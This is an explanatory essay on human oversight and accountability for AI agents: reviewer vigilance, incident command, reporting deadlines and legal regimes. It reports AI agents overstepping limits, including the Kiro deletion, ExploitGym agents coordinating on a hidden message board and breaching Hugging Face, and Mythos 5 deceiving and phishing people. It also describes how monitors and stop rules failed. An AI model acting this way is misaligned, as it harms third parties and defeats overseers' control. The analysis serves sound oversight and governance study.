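In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the law can't expect a person to step in at the rare moment when a system fails, because that is when they are least ready. He links this to vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice anomalies while they passively monitor something. He cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, in which the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes.

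As the agent becomes safer, the reviewer's job becomes harder because dangerous requests are rarer. If only one request in a million were dangerous, the reviewer would wait more than 14 years on average to see one. The company would have fewer disasters, but it could no longer count on the reviewer to stop the remaining ones.

### How often people say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

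A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.999% of requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read when a decision seems worth making. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't really measure attention to danger.

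The company's experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

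A reviewer with 300 requests a day would pass 50 in just over an hour. If they caught 5% of dangerous actions, one would get through every 351 working days on average, compared with every 333 with no review.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real developers may do better. Anthropic also published the result as an argument for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Even so, developers three times as careful as the testers would still approve most dangerous commands. Tiredness can't fully explain the approvals either, since more than four in five testers said yes near the start.

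Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Each of these users can be held responsible for that choice, but when so many people make it, the design of the prompts is probably at fault too.

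### Whether accountability makes people more careful

If overseers are inattentive, a manager might try holding them accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They counted omission errors, in which people missed a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which people followed the aid even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. People made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

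This supports accountability, but only for the right thing. An overseer whose manager measures how quickly they clear requests is accountable for speed, and will probably deliver it. Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, but not that catching dangerous commands was part of the test.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In a 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability from outside made no overall difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so a law that relies on making overseers aware of the bias may do little to prevent omissions.

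Seeing a system fail doesn't reliably remove the bias either. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe route.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025, and it is hard to say who the overseer was. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

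AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change. According to the Financial Times, the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions, and the engineer in this case didn't need a second approval. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon's reply, a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, gave the cause as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the event was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. It also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and any tool or manual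 action could have caused the same problem.

Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But calling it "user error" doesn't identify which user made the error. If the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, the engineer lacked information, and whoever configured the role is at least partly responsible for the mistake. Neither account establishes whether Kiro requested the engineer's approval before deleting anything, or whether the request made the consequences clear. Without those facts, nobody outside Amazon can say whether the engineer met the four conditions.

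Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the cause was simply user error, while Amazon says it adds safeguards after incidents of any size. Either way, only Amazon could have required the second approval, so it should answer for the absence of that requirement. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption. Engineers could still refuse a particular deletion, but such a target rewards them for letting the tool continue.

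Amazon again cited user error in March 2026 to explain one of the outages in its online shop. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but acknowledged that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. This may have been a commission error in Skitka's terms, depending on whether the engineer had better information available.

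### The Uber crash in Tempe

The person closest to a failure can face consequences much more serious than a critical press statement. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Htin writes that Vasquez was streaming *The Voice* on Hulu.

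The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's own system was driving, and Uber's system sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

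Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge", someone who soaks up responsibility for a badly designed system. The label is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", but it is only half right here. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and full authority to use them, and the safety board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Boredom explains why her attention drifted, but it doesn't excuse watching a programme. The board also criticised Uber for putting one person in a monotonous job with too little to keep her alert. It is unjust that only Vasquez faced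 a criminal charge.

Uber and AWS were each responsible for the absence of a second person who might have caught the mistake. The AWS engineer had a stronger excuse than Vasquez if the permissions really were unexpected. The engineer probably remained anonymous more because the Cost Explorer outage killed nobody than because of any difference in fault.

### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how ordinary people assign blame when a person and an AI system both contribute to harm. British and American participants read a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100.

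In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. The second study, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen the goal and the method.

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

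Ratings of how far each party caused the harm followed the same pattern. Participants blamed whoever chose the harmful method, and it made little difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even though the action was the same. When the developer was added in another version, participants judged it to be a major cause despite its distance from the harm, and they rated the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause than before.

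These were short stories about an obvious crime, and the participants were not judges or jurors. None of these results tested someone who approved an action the AI had proposed. Still, they suggest why an approval log is dangerous for an overseer. An agent that improvises a deletion resembles the second row of the table, where the user's blame score is 50. Once the log shows that the user approved the deletion, the case looks more like the first row, even though the user may have spent only ten seconds on the request.

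Participants also put a lot of blame on the AI, which can't pay compensation or answer to a forum. Investigators who did the same could hold both the overseer and the company less accountable than they should.

### Checkpoints on irreversible actions

Htin argues that regulators who require a task people can't reliably perform are in effect requiring a breach of duty. The argument is convincing in the case of a reviewer with 300 requests a day. The review prevents very little, but it gives people someone to blame, so its main effect is to move responsibility from the company to the reviewer.

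The argument is weaker when there are only a few well-designed checkpoints. Suppose the company requires approval only when the agent wants to delete data or make a payment, and these requests are 1% of the total but include all the dangerous ones. The reviewer then gets three requests a day and can spend 20 minutes on each. If that raised the catch rate to 80%, a dangerous action would get through about once every seven years instead of about once every 18 months. The 80% is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence for it. The reviewer could still become complacent, because a dangerous request would arrive only once every 333 working days.

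Reviewers therefore need a checkpoint that makes them think, as well as fewer requests. Htin recommends "friction roles", which deliberately slow a decision down. In his example, a judge must enter their reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score. Software could similarly ask a user to type which system they expect to lose data before it shows what a deletion command will affect. At PocketOS, the user would presumably have typed "staging", and the software could have refused to continue because the volume was in production.

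Automated checks can handle most of the remaining requests, but in March, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user is the best person to ask about consent, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding, goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

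An inattentive person behind the automated check adds very little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting harmless fake requests among the real ones. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. With one fake deletion request a week, a reviewer would see about 67 fakes for every real dangerous request and would have a reason to keep looking. The company would also learn the reviewer's catch rate within a year, which would take decades using real requests alone.

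The same figures would help an investigator after a disaster in which a reviewer approved a deletion as obvious as the fakes. If the company's reviewers usually catch nine fakes in ten, the investigator has reason to question that reviewer, but if they usually catch one in ten, there is more reason to question the managers who relied on them.

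## Who takes charge when an agent fails

Someone has to take charge after an overseer catches or approves a bad action. The overseer usually can't, because a person who watches one agent has no authority over the payments, legal and customer service teams, all of which may have to act within the hour. Companies that run large computer systems give this job to an incident lead, who directs the response to a failure and can make decisions across teams. The idea comes from firefighters in California, who found in the 1970s that crews from several agencies could arrive at the same wildfire with nobody in overall command.

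### From the first signal to closure

In its bad refund run, the billing agent starts paying at 14:02 and sends 300 refunds a minute. Suppose a monitor on the payment system raises an alarm at 14:05 because one credential has made 900 refunds in three minutes. What happens next depends on the company's decision rights, a written statement of who may stop an agent, approve its restart and notify those affected. The billing company's statement might look like this.

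| Step | Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Declare an incident | Anyone who sees the alarm, including Priya Shah, the clerk |
| Severity rating | Set the level, raise it or lower it | The on-call engineer sets it, anyone may raise it, and only the incident lead may lower it |
| Naming a lead | Appoint the lead or replace them | The on-call engineer leads until the duty manager names someone else |
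| Stopping the agent | Pause it or cancel its credentials | The lead, the on-call engineer or Helen Marsh, the risk owner, each acting alone |
| Preserving evidence | Let anyone wipe or rebuild a system | The lead |
| Notification | Tell customers, suppliers and regulators | The lead, who takes legal advice but doesn't need the lawyers' permission |
| Restart | Let the agent run again | Tom Reilly, the chief operating officer, after reading the chief risk officer's written view |
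| Review | Choose the reviewer and close the incident | The chief risk officer |

Stopping an agent should need the least permission, because a mistaken stop usually costs little. With its safeguards, the billing agent saves $200,000 in a normal month, or about $275 an hour. The refund run pays out $375 a second. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of a pause and L the loss that the pause would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile when p × L > c, or p > c/L. At 14:05, about $270,000 has yet to be paid out. An hour's pause is then worthwhile if p is above 275/270,000, or roughly one in a thousand, so the engineer should stop the agent even if 499 alarms in 500 are false.

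Whether to pause an agent depends partly on how much damage or waste the pause would cause. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the data split between two systems, and interrupting a large training run wastes a lot of computing. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. The company should therefore assess in advance what pausing each agent would damage or waste, and build a way to pause it safely.

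The severity rating should reflect the worst thing the signal could plausibly mean, rather than the damage so far. At 14:05 nobody has complained about the refunds, but customers rarely complain about receiving money, so the lack of complaints doesn't mean the incident is minor.

Marsh is a poor choice of lead, even though she owns the risk. She approved the refund limits, so she has a motive to believe they worked. The lead also shouldn't repair anything personally, because an engineer absorbed in a log may not notice that nobody has called the bank. At the end of a shift, the lead should hand over in writing and include any observations that are still unexplained.

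Repairing a system quickly often conflicts with preserving evidence. The quickest repair may be to wipe a server and rebuild it, but that destroys the records an investigator needs. Somebody has to copy the records first or decide that the repair can't wait.

Restarting the agent needs the most permission, because the people who ask for it are usually behind on their work. Before he agrees, Reilly should find out what caused the failure and whether anyone has tested the repair. He should also ask what people noticed that the supposed cause doesn't explain.

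### Who knew what at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline, which also shows who was responsible for handling the problem over time.

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what the team did with this information.

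On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The message board was not part of the test, but their advice was somewhat understandable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, and the alarm may have looked like the test working normally. OpenAI does not indicate that the responders knew another team had seen a message board a month earlier.

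Late on 4 July, the agents crashed a shared software service by overloading it. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Leaders with real authority were now involved, but they didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They responded to what looked like a break-in through a software flaw, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July after repairs. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

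Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, when an alarm about its own systems went off. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the message board.

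Raftari's diagnosis includes "detection without decisive escalation", which fits, but the failure took a different form each time. In May, the team had the information but apparently no duty to pass it on. In June, the on-call staff had enough information to question the run but judged that it could continue. In July, the leaders could have stopped everything but lacked the one fact that might have persuaded them to.

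A stop on 27 June would have come two weeks before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. That alone might not have prevented anything, because agents in other runs were also using the board, and the model that did most of the damage was learning from the same environment. But it would have helped if it had led someone to ask whether anyone at OpenAI had seen this before.

An incident lead can stop only the agents that somebody has listed. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

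OpenAI published two assessments of its early handling of the incident on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post about the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". OpenAI therefore admits only in the blog post that someone failed to do what they ought to have done.

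### OpenAI's new rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI now expects staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before July, someone seems to have needed a reason to stop a suspicious run. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read the models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when they find something worrying. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

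This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if someone had rated the alert as severe. The responders that day identified the activity correctly but decided it was acceptable, whereas the new rule requires a pause unless the alert is a false positive. Much now depends on the severity rating, and OpenAI is writing a list of triggers for it, which includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to defeat another company's security.

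OpenAI has also promised to specify which teams must join the response to a misaligned model, and who has the authority to pause or end the model's activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to those affected and approve a restart. In August it described much of this as future work. It listed the decisions but did not publish who is responsible for each one. Even if a team is named, each member may wait for someone else to act.

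OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after investigators had studied the incident for weeks, and the next one may look different. The time limits allow half an hour for the notice and half an hour for the decision. An hour is quick enough for an intrusion that unfolds over several days, but the refund run would have finished 45 minutes before the hour was up, so the billing company needs to pause first and investigate afterwards.

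### What remains unexplained

The published accounts still don't identify who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity advisory firm, collects complaints from several security specialists. Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew which service the agents were attacking, and that failing to add monitoring there was "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit objects that OpenAI told other organisations to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do.

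The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, set out to explain the agents' behaviour, so it doesn't settle the question of ownership. METR and Redwood Research (2026) had three researchers at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems were therefore outside their scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI set those limits and hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Without the instructions, readers can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test.

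Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he requested. He had not compelled OpenAI to hand them over, and according to Platformer, nothing required the company to publish as much detail as it did. State attorneys general have stronger powers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others had asked it to preserve internal documents.

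### When someone else runs the test

OpenAI built the models, ran the test and owned the alarms in its own incident. In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, different organisations did those jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models. AISI designed the test, deliberately gave the agents internet access and ran them with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off.

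On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the response. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to add malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They declared an incident, ended every run and isolated the machines, all within an hour of the alarm.

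This response was much better than OpenAI's, probably because the people who understood the test could also stop it. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated monitor for watching the test as it ran, and its general security system detected the traffic only when the agent used Tor.

AISI also handled most of the follow-up. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted. It reviewed all 122 runs and, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking*, began searching about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes, but the office did not immediately answer.

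The developers' part is less clear. OpenAI heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alarm and one day before the public announcement. The delay did little harm because AISI had already stopped the runs. A similar delay could matter a lot if the same model were running elsewhere, because AISI could stop only its own tests and would need the developer to restrict the model everywhere else.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had allowed internet access for earlier generations of models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough, and some of its instructions misled agents into believing they had to go beyond the intended task to solve it. These mistakes explain only some of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, although that model was used in only 43 of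 the 122 runs. The developer is responsible for how readily its model deceives people, and the evaluator is responsible for what the model can access.

Anthropic has since put some of this division in writing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists practices it asks outside testers to accept when they run unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, testers must keep the agent off the internet and check this before every evaluation. They must confirm that the task has a solution, state in the instructions what is off limits, and watch the agent live. If the agent goes out of bounds, their monitor should alert a person and end the run.

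Under these terms, the evaluator may stop a run, but the developer decides whether testing resumes. Anthropic used that power after the incidents, when it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the new practices were in place. This power is reasonable for safety, but it could weaken evaluators' independence, since a developer could also pause the work of an evaluator whose findings it disliked. An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting how long the developer can suspend testing without giving a public reason.

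OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and incident notices with its outside testers. In a similar case OpenAI had with Irregular, a testing company, models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Each side therefore had its own idea of how to run a test with internet access.

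AISI and Anthropic each investigated the Mythos 5 incident. In October, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported AISI's finding that the model kept attacking even when researchers made it clear the target was real. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both conclusions may be right, but each suits the organisation that reached it, so it helps that AISI also planned an outside review by METR.

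### When the reporting clock starts

A person with the right to notify a regulator also needs a deadline for doing so. The EU Code of Practice sets several deadlines for the companies that sign it, and California and New York set deadlines by law.

| Rule | First report due | Type of incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach |
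| EU Code | 10 days | Death |
| EU Code | 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to fundamental rights |
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days | Critical safety incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incident |

The EU deadlines depend on the type of harm, which makes sense because damage to a power grid is more urgent than damage to property. But they also give companies a reason to dispute the type, since a company would gain ten days by calling a breach "damage to property". California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify.

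All of these deadlines count from when the company learns of an incident, which can be long after the harm. If all three rules had covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, deadlines counted from that day would have fallen on 14 July (72 hours), 16 July (five days) and 26 July (15 days). OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and counting from then moves the deadlines to 23 July, 25 July and 4 August. OpenAI went public on 21 July, before all three of these later deadlines but ten days after the intrusion began.

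The gap can be far longer than that. If the reporting deadline were counted from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the count would not have started for seven months after the January incident that Anthropic at first missed. A company that never searched its records would never have had to report the incident.

A regulator could count the deadline from when the company should have known. The EU Code goes a little way towards this, because it also covers cases in which a company has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. For OpenAI, that date might have been 17 July, when some of its staff knew that agents had been reaching the internet without permission and Hugging Face had just announced an intrusion. But the OpenAI staff who contacted Hugging Face that day may have known nothing about the agents, so the regulator would have to decide whether the company counts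 as knowing what one of its teams knows.

What one team knows should probably count as known to the company, because otherwise a company benefits from keeping its teams apart. The objection is that companies would protect themselves by reporting every odd alert, and a small regulator might then overlook the serious ones. A short first report would limit this burden. The company would give the date, the system and what it suspects, then complete the account later.

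Even a strict test of what a company should have known wouldn't have covered the warnings of May and June, because they came before the break-in and these rules mostly apply to harm that has already happened. Companies handle near misses themselves, so discovering them depends on employees who are willing to mention them.

### Blameless review and individual sanction

An engineer who notices something odd may hesitate to report it, because they may have caused it or may have to halt a run that senior colleagues care about. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews after incidents. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, recommends assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Reviewers look for what made the mistake easy to make, and nobody loses their job for an honest account.

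The best argument for protecting people who report mistakes comes from aviation. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then passed a law protecting those who reported, and controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year under it. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but people need to know about a problem to fix it.

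Opponents reply that a review without consequences isn't accountability, which for Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions. They have a point, since people whose bank accounts have been drained will find it hard to accept "everyone meant well" as an explanation. A company can also misuse such a review by blaming "the system" when a particular executive refused to pay for monitoring. And some conduct, such as deleting the logs after an incident, deserves punishment even if punishing it discourages reporting.

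The usual compromise is a just culture, in which the company protects people who make honest mistakes but not people who act recklessly. David Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), written for hospitals, is one of the best-known versions, and its distinctions apply easily to the billing company. Shah made an ordinary error when she attached the wrong list, so the company should support her and rename the files. An engineer who closes refund alarms without reading them, because every earlier one was false, has drifted into a risky habit and needs coaching and better alarms. A manager would be reckless to order staff to ignore the alarms until the end of the quarter, knowing that the agent has no limit on total refunds. The company should punish that manager even if no money is lost.

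The on-call staff of 27 June are harder to judge. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposed asking in such cases whether a similarly qualified person in the same position would have done the same. OpenAI could try this by showing the original alert to ten engineers who don't know the outcome. If eight of them let the run continue, punishing the person who gave the advice would achieve little, because the next person on call would probably do the same. If eight stop it, the reviewers have a reason to ask what was different that day.

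Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, thinks that who decides whether conduct was reckless matters more than exactly where recklessness begins. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that the facts alone don't settle the question. Someone has to judge the conduct, usually after learning how badly it turned out. If that person is the executive who set the deadline, they will tend to blame junior staff for being reckless. A company can reduce this problem by having people from outside the affected department judge the conduct, and by applying the same test to whoever approved the restart.

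The timing of a report can also help separate the cases. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA-run scheme within ten days, as long as there was no crime or accident. A deployer could make a similar promise for mistakes involving agents, perhaps with a 24-hour limit. An engineer who had left a password in the wrong file would then have a strong reason to report it quickly, while one who hid the mistake would lose the protection.

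Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and a frank review can later become evidence in a lawsuit or a state investigation. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers during its response, and the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. Companies often arrange investigations this way partly because a court may then let them keep some of the findings confidential. An engineer deciding whether to describe what they saw in late May would want to know who else could read it.

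## Making a named person answerable by law

The billing company made Tom Reilly sign for the risk of losing its database, but it could drop that rule at any time. Finance, aviation and medicine also have rare, ruinous failures, and in those fields the law requires companies to identify in advance someone who will answer for such failures. These laws differ in who must answer, what that person must do before a failure, and whether a regulator can punish that person afterwards or only the employer.

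### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, in which taxpayers paid for banks' failures. After HBOS, a large bank, collapsed, the regulator fined only one of its executives. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a parliamentary commission complained of an "accountability firewall" that let senior bankers say they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. This was an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

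The Senior Managers & Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives its purpose as protecting consumers and markets, and making firms safer, through individual accountability. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm assigns each key area of its business to a senior manager and applies to the regulator to approve that person. A statement of responsibilities records what the manager answers for, so nobody has to work this out after a failure.

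To punish a manager for the firm's own breach of the rules, the regulator has to establish four things:

- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The breach happened in the part of the business that the manager was responsible for.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

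The last of these is the "reasonable steps" test. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the test is objective, meaning the regulator compares the manager with a reasonable person in the same role with the same knowledge. A manager who fails it can face a large fine or a ban from the industry. Parliament originally put the burden on managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government abandoned this before it took effect. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

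The regulator can't use this route if a bank's agent destroys something valuable but the bank has broken no rule. It could still act against a careless manager under the regime's conduct rules, which set personal standards such as acting with due skill, care and diligence. The FCA also requires firms to control their affairs with adequate risk management, so a serious failure will often reveal a breach by the firm as well.

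### Reasonable steps at TSB

The closest precedent for an agent failure is probably the British bank TSB's computer migration. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. The system malfunctioned, many customers could not use their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

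The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing properly, and in particular that TSB had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. It did not expect him to have found the faults himself, but an executive who depends on a supplier has to test what the supplier promises.

Suppose a British bank ran the billing agent and Reilly was its senior manager for operations and technology. After the bad refund run, the FCA would probably want to know whether he had given the work to competent people, checked on them, and known that the agent could pay out an unlimited total. Under its guidance, the FCA judges a manager by what a competent person in the same role would have done at the time, so the $307,500 loss would not by itself prove that he had failed. His signed record and the chief risk officer's written view would help him, but much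 less if he had received and ignored Daniel Cole's warning about the missing limit.

A clean pilot would be weak evidence of reasonable steps. Reilly would do better to show that he had tested the backups.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

American regulators took a narrower approach to automated trading. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 and which took effect in 2011. The rule requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes, and to review those controls regularly. Every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

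Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was subject to the rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician had not copied new code to one of the servers that sent out orders, and nobody checked the work. Old code on that server split each customer's order into smaller ones. It was supposed to stop when it had filled the order, but Knight had moved the function that kept count and never retested the code.

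When the market opened, the server kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and cost Knight over $460 million. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody had the job of acting on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses.

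The rule had required Knight to look for this kind of danger. According to the SEC, Knight's review mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, when it should have considered how its order router might malfunction. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* also lists findings that Knight had not connected the account that received the trades to automated controls on the firm's total exposure, and that it had too little written guidance for staff on responding to a serious technical incident. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it.

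The 2012 certification by Knight's chief executive was also inadequate. Its main purpose was to state that the firm's controls complied with the rule, and it did not do so. The rule lets a broker keep the certificate in its own files, so the SEC had no particular reason to notice the omission before the disaster.

NYU Law's *Defendant Name* records that the SEC censured Knight, ordered it not to break the rule again and made it hire an independent consultant. Knight also paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The SEC brought *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) against the company and did not charge its chief executive.

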